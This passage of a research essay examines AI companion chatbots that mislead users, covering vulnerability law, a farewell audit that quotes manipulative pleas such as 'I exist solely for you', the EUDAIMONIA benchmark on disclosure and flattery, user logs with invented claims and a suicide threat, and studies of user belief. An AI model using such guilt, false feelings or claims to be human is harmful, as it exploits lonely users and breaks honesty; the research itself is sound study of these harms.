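Wongbandue lived in the United States, but his case shows how hard the group test can be to apply. He was 76, but the average person of that age has no serious cognitive impairment, and he had not been diagnosed with dementia. "People who have had a stroke and are sometimes confused" describes him better, but a company would find that group much harder to identify in advance. A court might not need the group test at all if it thought that a chatbot's flat claim to be real, next to a blue tick, could mislead the average consumer despite the small label.

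The test has become somewhat more flexible. Under the Commission's guidance, vulnerability can depend on context and is not limited to the characteristics listed in the directive, so it could include loneliness or grief. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. A court could therefore consider how readily ordinary people attribute a mind to a fluent chatbot, though the ruling concerned loans and insurance.

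Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Still Rational Actors?*, a Chinese study of American rules for companions, that internet regulation assumes a rational user, but that a companion can gradually wear down her ability to decide for herself. A user who matches the average consumer when she signs up may no longer do so when her subscription comes up for renewal a year later. They therefore want regulators to watch how the relationship develops and to require "protective friction", instead of relying on a single disclosure.

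### Vulnerability that the product creates

If companions can change their users in this way, vulnerability is partly an effect of the product. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest how this could happen. They identify traits of companions that may do harm and propose possible causes and effects of each, as hypotheses for others to test.

One trait is that the relationship has no natural end. Human friends move away, drift apart or die, but a companion doesn't age, and the company earns more if the user stays. So the user usually has to end the relationship, and leaving can feel like abandoning someone. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who knew that the companion was "a program" but worried about what would happen to her if he could no longer talk to her. The companion had told him that she would be alone, and he had read that she would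 cease to exist if he deleted his account.

The user was unsure whether his companion was sentient, but he still felt obliged to stay with her. Someone who sees even a one-in-twenty chance that a friend will suffer may feel the same obligation. A companion's claim to be lonely can therefore influence a user who mostly disbelieves it, and the pressure grows as the user becomes more attached. He may not have been vulnerable at all when he installed the app.

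However, a company can end the relationship overnight. When Sony stopped repairing its AIBO robot dogs, owners in Japan held mourning ceremonies. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from its main interface, some users mourned the older model. An update that changes a companion's personality can also feel like a death. By causing this grief, the company may make its users more willing to believe a new companion that says it remembers them.

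Knox and colleagues say that such a shutdown may also amount to deception, because users find out that company decisions shaped a relationship that had seemed genuine. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of deception, which requires someone to misrepresent something wilfully, since a company that closes an unprofitable product misrepresents nothing by doing so. The company would come much closer to deceiving users if it advertised a companion who will "always be there" while it was planning the closure.

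Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could plan for endings. A companion might gradually encourage more independence, or its story might end, much as some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left. Companies could arrange insurance to keep servers running after a closure, or commit to releasing the code. Knox and colleagues also imagine a companion that comes to prefer long periods of rest, or wants a dignified termination. Unless the software really had such wishes, the designer would be making another false claim about its feelings to free users from an earlier one.

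O'Driscoll and Dechant describe how everyday use might have a similar effect without any shutdown. An isolated user feels less anxious after talking to a companion that is always available and never judges her, so she comes back. Human company, with its misunderstandings and compromises, begins to seem harder. She gets less practice at it and relies more on the companion. They accept that companions can relieve loneliness in the short term, but the long-term effect they describe is still a clinical concern rather than a research finding.

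Locating deception in the user's vulnerability risks excusing the company by treating Wongbandue's confusion as the problem. The philosopher Robert Goodin instead holds that people are vulnerable to particular others, and that the more power one party has over another's interests, the greater its duty to protect them (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability*, 2012). Eva Kittay adds that it matters how the dependence came about. A companion company bears more responsibility because it typically controls whether the companion continues to exist and has often worked to make the user attached.

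### Paternalism and bad moments

Calling a group vulnerable can harm its members. Rogers and colleagues describe how this happened in medical research. The Belmont Report, an influential 1979 American statement of research ethics, named groups that needed special protection, including the very sick and people in institutions. Critics say this kind of labelling led researchers to leave children, pregnant women and older people out of studies, so doctors knew less about how to treat them. A rule that kept older or disabled people away from companion chatbots could similarly deny them something useful, and it would insult the many who understand what they are talking to.

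Rogers and colleagues don't reject the concept of vulnerability. They want protection to support people's ability to run their own lives wherever possible, and they warn that clumsy protection can itself create pathogenic vulnerability. Some measures meet this standard better than others. The senators asked companies whether they can alert relatives or caregivers to worrying conversations, and what that would mean for privacy. Wongbandue's family tried hard to keep him at home, and the police told them that they could not stop him from leaving. Alerts might have helped them, but would also let relatives monitor a competent adult's private life. Requiring a chatbot to tell the truth when someone sincerely asks whether it is a person doesn't restrict users. Wongbandue would still have been free to leave after an honest answer, and the requirement needs no list of vulnerable groups.

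Another objection is that the groups are artificial because anyone can be vulnerable. The legal theorist Martha Fineman regards vulnerability as a universal and permanent part of human life, and dislikes the phrase "vulnerable populations" because it suggests victimhood. A confident 35-year-old professional may be easy to mislead on the night her marriage ends, and no age check would identify her. Critics reply that if everyone is vulnerable, calling someone vulnerable no longer helps decide whom to help first.

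Distinguishing potential from actual vulnerability resolves much of this difficulty. Any user might become vulnerable, so the basic protections should cover everyone. Extra help can depend on what is happening to a particular person, regardless of group. This is more practical for companion chatbots than for most products, because users often say how they are. When Wongbandue mentioned his stroke, the software could have plainly reminded him that nobody was waiting in New York.

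The same ability can be abused. Xin and colleagues discuss "vulnerability capture", in which a system recognises signs of loneliness or anxiety and responds with support that deepens the user's dependence. A company that can tell when a user is confused or grieving can use that information to correct her false beliefs, or to have the chatbot say "I missed you" when it will affect her most.

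## How often chatbots mislead, and whether companies mean them to

Companies could count how often their companion chatbots send the message "I missed you", because they have the chat logs. Outside researchers have to estimate this. Some pose as users and record the replies, some send test messages to the language models that such apps run on, and some ask users to share their chat logs. None of these methods shows whether anyone at the company wanted the chatbot to send those messages.

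### Replies to a goodbye

Julian De Freitas, who studies marketing at Harvard Business School, and two colleagues looked at how companion chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas explains that a goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which is a tempting moment for a company to act if its app earns money from engagement.

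The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. They exchanged four messages each way with the app, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations and the goodbyes came from a prepared list, so the 1,200 farewells did not come from actual users, but the replies did come from the apps.

Two coders then checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app with a mental health focus, produced none. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026) gives the overall rate as "over one-third". The exact figure is 37.4% without Flourish and 31% across all 1,200 replies.

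The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. The table combines results from the audit and two of those experiments. The shares add to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
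|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
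| Neutral goodbye | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |

Many of these replies manipulate without deceiving. "You're leaving already?" puts pressure on a user but contains no false claim. Replies classed as emotional neglect come closest to "I missed you", because they imply that the companion will suffer when the user leaves. Of the 1,000 replies from the five manipulative apps, about 79 (8%) were of this kind.

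Users said goodbye only about 11% to 20% of the times they left, depending on the data set, and more often after long conversations. At those rates, someone who has one conversation a day would get a manipulative reply to a goodbye 15 to 27 times a year, and one that implies hurt feelings three to six times. This rough estimate gives the five apps equal weight regardless of how many users they have, and ignores everything a companion says before the goodbye.

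In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received either a plain reply or one of the tactics. Those who got the plain reply stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent about 0.25 messages each. Those who got "I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages each. Harvard Gazette reports an increase of "up to 14-fold", though the extra time was only about 82 seconds.

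Questionnaires suggested that curiosity and anger kept people writing, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The guilt result is relevant to deception because someone who believed she was hurting Jessie would probably feel guilty. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One reassured Jessie with "You take care of yourself too", while another answered a plea with "you're going to stop existing lol". So the pleas delayed people but apparently did not convince many of them that Jessie would suffer. But these were paid participants who had just met Jessie, and the researchers expected little guilt without an established relationship. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but this does not show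 how well it would work with a companion that someone has known for a year.

In the last experiment, people read a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app. Replies that used restraint or emotional neglect made them much more inclined to quit the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" message had neither effect, although it had kept people longest. De Freitas adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they perceive an intention to manipulate, so noticing the tactic offers some protection. But many people don't notice it. In an interview for Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), De Freitas suggests that regulators may need to decide which imperceptible tactics are acceptable. A company that kept whatever tactic held users longest and annoyed them least would end up with something like the "one more thing" message, and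 its companion would not need to claim any feelings.

### EUDAIMONIA and other benchmarks

An audit covers a few apps in one kind of situation, while a benchmark, a fixed set of test messages with rules for scoring the replies, lets researchers compare many models on many kinds of behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on a "Social AI Design Code", which the researchers wrote after listening sessions with more than 30 psychologists and discussions with safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, chatbots should be open about not being human, protect intimacy between people, and not prolong conversations at the user's expense.

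The benchmark tests nine requirements that a judge can check in a single reply. Among other things, a model must not express feelings, invent a personal life, flatter the user or offer itself as a replacement for human company. It must also disclose that it is an AI when a user shows signs of treating it as a real person. In response to one test message, Claude Sonnet 4 presented itself as the only person who understood the user's work, while Grok 4.7 replied that it doesn't experience things the way a person would.

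The messages come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Huang and colleagues used a series of AI judges to find casual opening messages that ChatGPT had answered in breach of the code, and kept 322. They then had language models rewrite other WildChat messages to make a breach more likely, which added 647. For each of the 969 messages, they listed the requirements it could lead a model to break. That produced 3,147 checks, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether each model passed them.

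The 26 models failed between 13.8% and 67.3% of the checks. Grok 3, from February 2025, had the highest failure rate, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, had the lowest. GPT-6 Astra failed 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general tests of ability. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason barely changed its failure rate. The DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download, mostly failed between 55% and 65%.

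The 26 models failed, on average, 63% of the checks on whether they disclose that they are AI, and even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1%. When Huang and colleagues compared the four models released in September 2026 with each company's previous one, the new models had improved less on disclosure than on any other requirement, and Claude Opus 5.5 had got worse by 16.3 percentage points. That finding about improvement held when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the replies but not when GPT-5.4 did, and GPT-5.4 agreed with human judges on disclosure only 60% of the time.

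Failing to disclose is also a milder fault than it may sound. Unlike the Meta chatbot that told Thongbue Wongbandue it was human, most of these models only fail to mention that they aren't a person when someone seems to be treating them as one.

None of these percentages measures how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use. If a model claims to have feelings in one conversation out of a thousand, and researchers send it only the messages that drew those claims, it may well fail on half of them, though its ordinary rate is still one in a thousand. EUDAIMONIA selects its messages in this way. Out of 560,969 casual opening messages, its judges confirmed breaches in reply to 1,047, fewer than one in 500. That isn't the true rate either, because the cheaper judges that did the early sorting may have discarded real breaches. For most of the checks, the researchers also added a requirement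 to a message's list only if at least one of three older models had broken it.

The results are more useful for comparing models, because changing the judge altered the rates but hardly changed the ranking. As judges, GPT-5.4 found attempts to prolong the conversation in 79.3% of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.6 found them in 49.3%. Developers' having seen the test does not fully explain why the newest models did well. Huang and colleagues published the opening messages in May 2026 but held back 229 longer conversations, on which Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra again had the lowest rates, at 20.1% and 24.0%.

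Testing only opening messages also leaves out what happens later in a conversation. In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues had a language model play the user and continue conversations with three chatbot models. When the first reply respected a requirement, the chatbot broke it within the next three exchanges 46% of the time.

The benchmark's greatest limitation for companion chatbots is that it tests models without a persona. Huang and colleagues sent each message with no other instructions, whereas a companion app would have told the model to be a loving girlfriend called Mia. Their code also lets an informed adult ask for role-play, so a partner the user requested doesn't necessarily break it by saying "I missed you". Testing the model's replies can't show whether the user is informed, because that depends on what she believes.

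Three other benchmarks can't supply the missing prevalence figure either, because they use prompts written to provoke the behaviour they measure. For AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user talk to models over several turns and counted humanlike behaviours, such as claims to have feelings. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after a few turns, so single-message tests would miss them. DarkBench, by Kran and colleagues (2025), uses invented prompts to look for dark patterns, including flattery and attempts to make users come back. INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), deals most directly with companionship. Its 368 prompts are modelled on what people write on Reddit about their companions, and it scores whether a reply encourages the attachment or keeps some distance.

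### What users' own logs contain

Users' chat logs show what companions say to people who have used them for months. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories when prompted for moments such as a bedtime conversation. Some of the relationships were with companion apps, and others were with general assistants such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

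Several of the exchanges would be hard to find with a script. One woman's chatbot wrote an essay for her and added an acknowledgement to "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she was willing, and their romance began. Another participant mentioned that he was tired of studying and asked his companion how it was. It replied that it now wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he used his next message to ask what was worrying it.

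The logs also contain false claims that affected users differently. A woman travelling alone sent her companion a photo of where she was. The companion recommended a nearby restaurant and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the trip was invented but still felt less lonely. Another woman asked whether her companion would look for her if he came into the real world. He said he would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". An auditor would count one false claim in each log, but only the second woman seems to have formed a false belief.

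Chen and Hiniker call the designs behind such experiences relationship-based deceptive patterns, which "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Most dark patterns rely on haste or inattention, as when a website hides the button for cancelling a subscription, but these rely on habits that help people in human relationships, such as reassuring a partner who seems insecure or making up after a quarrel. Like other dark patterns, they can work on someone who holds no false belief. One participant's companion would block her when they argued, and winning him back used up her free messages for the day, after which she had to pay. A benchmark that scores replies one at a time could easily miss this, because no single message in such a quarrel may look suspicious.

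Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is. They also volunteered and chose which parts of their logs to share, and some had already posted about their relationships in public. In the most alarming example, a companion on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to leave it. A user had created the companion, basing it on a character in a book who has a mental illness. Character.AI let the companion talk to the public and could have tried to prevent such threats, but this one could have happened without anyone at the company planning it. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but their evidence is about what companions did and doesn't establish how much of it anyone designed.

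### What would show intent

A company can instruct its companion chatbot to protest when users say goodbye, reward long conversations until the model learns to protest, or discover the protests in its logs and do nothing about them. Outsiders see the same message in each case. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the tactics in their study came from developers' instructions or from training, or whether designers knew how common they were.

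Because Flourish never used the tactics, the researchers argue that manipulation is not inevitable and that an app's purpose influences how it behaves. The first claim is convincing. If one company can build a companion that lets people leave, others can hardly blame the technology when theirs do not. The second claim is weaker, because the apps differ in more than purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on screen. If users had written those characters as jealous or possessive, a reply such as "No, you're not going" would be in character. It would be fairer to give every app the same mild-mannered persona and see whether the differences remained.

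Similarly, the fall in Grok's failure rate shows that these behaviours can change a great deal in 19 months, but not that xAI, which makes Grok, set out to change them. xAI also sells companions with glamorous, sexualised characters, so we can't infer what the company wants from its companions from a low score for the model on its own. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a relationship with Grok. When he said he felt better, it asked whether he wanted to "let me sweet-talk you for a while", and added that it had all the time in the world for him.

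Internal documents are better evidence because they record what people at a company considered. In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's standards for its chatbots, the same rules that Horwitz examined for the story about Wongbandue. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long and permitted chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. There is little doubt, then, that people at Meta had considered romantic talk with minors and allowed it.

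The same document is weaker evidence about chatbots that claim to be real people, because it doesn't permit such claims but only leaves them unforbidden. The staff may have decided to allow the claims, or may not have thought of them. They had ample opportunity to forbid them in 200 pages about what chatbots may say, so a charge of carelessness is easier to support than one of deceit. Billie was still inviting people to meet four months after Wongbandue's death. That would be evidence of something worse than carelessness if somebody at Meta had by then learned what the chatbot had told him.

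Documents can also be evidence that a company did not intend to mislead, as with OpenAI's account of its flattering GPT-4o update. But companies choose what to publish about their own mistakes, so such an account is weaker evidence than a document that a journalist or a court obtained.

Experiments on training show how a company could get false replies without wanting them. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write more warmly, using examples that changed the tone of replies but kept their content. The warmer models made considerably more factual errors than the originals. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A company that wanted only a kinder companion might therefore get one that agrees with an unhappy user's false beliefs.

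This result weakens any argument that a misleading reply is enough to show an intent to mislead. It doesn't show that claims like "I missed you" arise in the same way, because the experiment measured factual errors. A closer test would train a model on affectionate replies with every claim to feel something removed. If the model still produced claims that it missed people, those claims could be a side effect of warmth. If it didn't, a company whose companion regularly makes such claims would have to look for the cause in its instructions, its training examples or the ratings it rewards, all of which it controls.

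It is easy to tell whether a company meant some features to mislead, such as Replika's account-deletion screen. Intent is harder to establish for chatbots' replies to goodbyes, but the right record would settle it for a given app. One example would be an instruction telling the companion to object when users leave. Another would be a report of a test in which the company gave half its users a plea and the other half a plain goodbye, then kept the plea because people stayed longer. The test report would show intent even if a model had first written the plea by accident, because someone had seen its effect and chosen to keep it.

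Outsiders can find some evidence of a company's intent without such records. If they can find out which model an app uses, they can compare how it responds to a goodbye with and without the app's persona. Pleas to stay that appear only in the app must come from something the company or a user added. Outsiders could also study when companions start quarrels. There is no reason for quarrelling learned from romantic fiction to become more frequent when a user is about to run out of free messages. If it did, and paying users had fewer quarrels, the pattern would be difficult to explain without a decision or a reward that someone at the company had put in place.

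Repeating the farewell audit would be simpler still. The first results came out in 2025 and named the apps, so the companies have had more than a year to read them. A lower rate of manipulative replies on PolyBuzz or Talkie would suggest that the companies could have prevented them earlier. If most goodbyes on those apps still drew such replies, the companies could no longer say they didn't know about the problem, though they might say they had tried and failed to fix it.

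## What users believe, and whether telling them the truth changes it

Counting a companion's pleas to stay shows what users read, but researchers have to measure belief itself to find out which users were taken in. For example, two women in Chen and Hiniker's study read false claims from their companions, and only one seems to have believed them. Researchers have fairly often measured whether users believe a chatbot is human or has feelings, but they have measured the other three beliefs much less.

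### Mistaking a chatbot for a person

The usual measure is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then says which is the person. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform, using five-minute conversations. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. When it didn't have that character to play, they picked it 36% of the time. In a later run with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, judges picked GPT-5, again with a character to play, 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

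Companion apps also give their models a character, so the higher figures are more relevant. But the character in the experiment was meant only to pass for human. Judges took typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person, and a companion that explains a user's medication in perfect sentences shows none of these. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the students did slightly better than the online participants, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. A user could similarly ask a companion that claims to live nearby about the area.

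People also mistake humans for AI. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025) used a one-to-one version of the test, in which participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real humans to be human only 67% of the time. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that 61% of people in online discussions with no AI participant believed that there was one. Someone who calls a chatbot human may therefore be doing little more than guessing.

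*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) separates guessing from detection. It asked 786 people, who had just worked in small groups by text, whether each teammate was an AI. Leaving out the "not sure" answers, they said "AI" for 38% of the AI teammates and for 33% of the human ones. Researchers summarise such results with a measure called *d′*, which converts each share to a position on the bell curve (*z*) and takes the difference:

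*d′* = *z*(share of AIs called AI) − *z*(share of humans called AI)

If people cannot tell the two apart, the shares are equal and *d′* is zero. These shares give a *d′* of about 0.12, which is close to the study's figure of 0.117, and the margin of error for that figure includes zero.

In some experiments, people have been able to tell AI from humans. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people were right 72% of the time, though that is a very small group. Voice is harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that none of the speech systems it tested passed a Turing test, and that listeners who knew AI well were right 78.8% of the time, against 64.2% for those who knew it least. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that programs have passed only a very simple version of Turing's test, one in which people perform badly. That is a good objection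 if the question is whether machines are intelligent, but it matters less here because someone chatting for company is unlikely to question a chatbot as hard as a trained examiner would.

The bigger problem with Turing tests is that they hide whether the partner is a machine, whereas most companion users know this from the moment they download the app. In the Reddit community study, users treated the companion as fully human in very few posts. The tests show what can happen when a label is missing, or when the chatbot contradicts it, as "Big sis Billie" did. They also don't measure beliefs that come and go. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, an interview study of 16 young adults, said that when he is depressed "I start thinking that he's a real person", though on a better day he would have said that his companion was software.

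### Measuring belief in a chatbot's feelings

Surveys about feelings mostly build on a 2007 paper by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People typically rate a dog high in experience and low in agency, a robot moderate in agency and low in experience, and a human high in both. Judging how much of each a system has is called mind attribution.

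In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted the scale for companions. Their seven agency items include "My AI companion remembers things" and "My AI companion is capable of thinking". The eleven experience items include "My AI companion longs or hopes for things", "My AI companion experiences joy" and "My AI companion is capable of feeling hungry". Users rate each item from 1 ("not capable at all") to 7 ("fully capable"), and the researchers average the ratings in each group.

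A high agency score need not involve any mistake, because a companion that stores past chats does remember things in an ordinary sense. The experience score is a better guide to false belief, but it averages eleven items, so a user who is certain that her companion feels joy and equally certain that it never gets hungry will score somewhere in the middle. The item about longing is the closest to "I missed you", but the average doesn't show how users answered it.

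In the best-known survey of the general public, by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), about two-thirds of the 300 US participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, also cites a 2025 survey by Kang and colleagues in which a majority called ChatGPT conscious. By contrast, Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, mention research in which people judged language models' emotional capacity to be on a par with a rock's. The results probably differ partly because the questions did. Agreeing that a chatbot can feel pain is a much stronger claim than granting it "some chance" of experience.

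Banks and Li stopped 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and only two of them regularly used a companion chatbot. The participants were sceptical, and on a scale from 1 to 7 they rated AI in general 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience.

Companion users give higher ratings. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI, who rated their own companions an average of 4.73 for agency and 3.38 for experience. The experience rating is about a point higher than that of Banks and Li's passers-by, though still below the midpoint of 4. The comparison is loose, because the passers-by rated AI in general and the users rated a particular companion. Users' experience ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.54. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about a third of users were above the midpoint, crediting their companion with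 feelings more than they denied them.

*Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 101 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom used the product for more than three hours a week. Replika users generally had a more positive view of AI, while ChatGPT users were more cautious about it. Replika's design may have caused the difference, or people who already thought well of AI may have chosen Replika. In interviews, users of both products described deep attachment to chatbots but denied that the chatbots had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

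### Care, competence and loyalty

A user who thinks her companion has feelings may still doubt that it has any for her. One woman in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stopped talking to her companion for a while because she kept wondering whether he was only following his programming, "or did he genuinely like me". Few questionnaires include a direct question about this. In *Measuring Machine Companionship*, Banks (2025) developed a scale with 467 users and checked it with another 249. Users complete the phrase "My connection with [Name]", for example with "is its own reward". The scale measures how the connection feels to the user, so a person can give the connection the highest rating without thinking that the companion gets anything out of it.

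Hwang and colleagues come a little closer. They asked how much "liking each other" was present in conversations with the companion, but this was one of 18 words and phrases, alongside "smooth flow" and "enthusiasm", and they didn't report it separately. It would be easy to add a direct question, such as "If you stopped writing tomorrow, would it matter to your companion?"

Researchers have plenty of ratings of how capable users think their companions are, but little to check them against to see whether users credit companions with abilities they lack. Users in the same survey gave their companions 5.78 out of 7 for intelligence, a score that combines ratings on scales such as "incompetent" to "competent". Language models are competent at many things, so this score doesn't show whether users are overconfident. It would be more useful for researchers to ask users questions with known answers,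 such as whether the companion would alert anyone in an emergency or whether a professional body has licensed the "therapist" persona, and count the errors.

Researchers have the weakest measures of the belief that the companion serves only the user's interests. None of the 22 variables that Hwang and colleagues tracked concerns the company. The interviews in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* suggest why users' views of the company would be worth measuring. Most participants separated their companion from the company behind it, and blamed the company when a safety update made the companion colder. One woman's companion, on Claude, encouraged this by telling her that "they can fine-tune my parameters at any time". She was right that the company could change him, but its training had also helped produce the warmth she missed. People who credit the companion with the warmth and blame the company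 for the coldness overlook this.

### Why the methods disagree

Peters lists ten attitudes, from pretence to delusion, that could lead a user to say in a survey that her companion is conscious. Several of them are not beliefs. The user may give the answer she thinks the researchers expect, since news stories constantly describe chatbots in psychological language. She may also be showing loyalty to a group, such as a forum of Replika fans. Political scientists are familiar with such shows of loyalty. Some American conservatives told pollsters that Barack Obama was the Antichrist, but they did not panic, as people who believed it presumably would.

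Two other attitudes are harder to tell from belief. A user may imagine that the claim is true, as part of the game. Or she may act as if it were true because she thinks it is safer to treat a chatbot well in case it can suffer. She might then apologise to her companion every time she is late, yet still think it unlikely that it can feel anything.

The pressure to give an acceptable answer can also work in the other direction. Manoli and colleagues cite research in which people disapproved when they found out about users' relationships with Replika, and users often hesitated to mention them. Such users have a good reason to tell a researcher they know the chatbot is only a program, whether or not they believe it.

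Inferring beliefs from behaviour avoids this problem, but behaviour can have causes other than belief. Peters suggests that a user who denies that chatbots are conscious, yet feels guilty after insulting one, may have an implicit attitude that contradicts what she says. Psychologists look for such attitudes with timed sorting tasks, in which people respond faster to pairs of ideas that they associate with each other. Banks and Li discuss evidence that these indirect signs and people's stated views often disagree. But guilt may just be a habit carried over from dealing with people, like the politeness toward computers that Nass and his colleagues found. A fast response shows that someone associates chatbots with feelings, but years of advertising could create that association without convincing her that chatbots have feelings.

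### What a good test would include

Peters says that someone who treats a claim as true uses it in reasoning and decisions, and may hold it more or less firmly when evidence contradicts it. A test of internalised belief could examine both how users apply a claim and how firmly they hold it. It would first have to separate what users say within the story from what they believe about the real world. A researcher might ask a user, "In your story together, did Mia miss you this week?" and then, "While the app was closed, was there anything that missed you?" Someone who is pretending can answer yes to the first question and no to the second. It would be better to ask for a probability than a yes or no, because many users are probably unsure.

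The test would then need a choice in which acting on the belief costs money. The researcher could offer a user who is about to go on holiday either $20 or a setting that supposedly keeps Mia from feeling lonely while the user is away. A user who doesn't think Mia will be lonely has little reason to give up the money. Some users might still pay because they like the story to go well, so the researcher should offer players of an ordinary video game a similar choice about a favourite character. Only a greater willingness to pay for Mia would suggest belief. The researcher would have to tell participants afterwards what the setting really did, because otherwise the test would deceive them too.

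Next, the user would read a short, accurate account of how the app works and answer the questions again, once immediately and once a week later. Comparing the answers from before and after resembles the comparison in Tarsney's definition of deception. Asking the questions at different times of day and in different moods would also help, because the man who takes his companion for a person only when he is depressed would pass a single test given on an afternoon when he felt well.

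### How belief changes with use

Hwang and colleagues followed some of their survey participants for a month. They invited 139 users who had proved they had an established companion, and 110 began weekly chats with "Study Bot", a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its instructions were to listen, respond and keep its answers short. It had no face or backstory, but from the second week it could draw on earlier conversations. By the fourth week, 84 participants remained.

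| Average rating (1–7) | Own companion | Study Bot, week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (capacity to feel) | 3.38 | 2.71 | 2.67 | 2.76 | 2.66 |
| Agency (capacity to think and act) | 4.73 | 4.63 | 4.32 | 4.51 | 4.57 |
| Sense that the chatbot was aware of the user | 5.16 | 5.26 | 5.10 | 5.21 | 5.33 |
| Attachment | 4.84 | 4.63 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.65 |

The figures for users' own companions come from all 303 people in the first survey. Hwang and colleagues emphasise that most ratings of Study Bot moved toward those of people's own companions from the third week on, and they project that many would match after a few more sessions. The averages support a more modest conclusion, because ratings dropped in the second week and then recovered to near where they had started. The people who dropped out also tended to be less engaged, which would raise the later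 averages even if nobody had changed their mind.

Users' belief that the chatbot had feelings started low and stayed low, while their attachment fell and rose again. They rated their sense that the chatbot "was aware of me" above 5 out of 7 throughout, but rated its capacity to feel below 3. The high awareness score may not reflect belief, because the questionnaire asked whether users "had the feeling" that the AI was aware of them, and people can have that feeling about a character in a film. So, at least over four short conversations, people can become attached to a chatbot without becoming more convinced that it feels anything, as the make-believe view would predict.

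The study also gives some support to the other views. The same people consistently rated their own companions higher for feeling than Study Bot, by between 0.77 and 0.90 points. Their own companions may have claimed to have feelings, which would support the view that design deceives, or the difference may have grown out of a longer relationship. Users who gave their own companions higher ratings for feeling also tended to rate Study Bot higher, by about two-thirds of a point for each extra point. That points to something in the user, whether a lasting tendency to see minds in machines or a belief learned from the first companion.

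All of these people were companion users before the study began, so it can't show how the first belief forms. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) instead randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika for three weeks or to do a different activity, which prevents people's existing interest in companions from skewing the comparison. But it randomised use, not belief, so if people who anthropomorphise Replika more are also more affected by it, something else about them could explain both.

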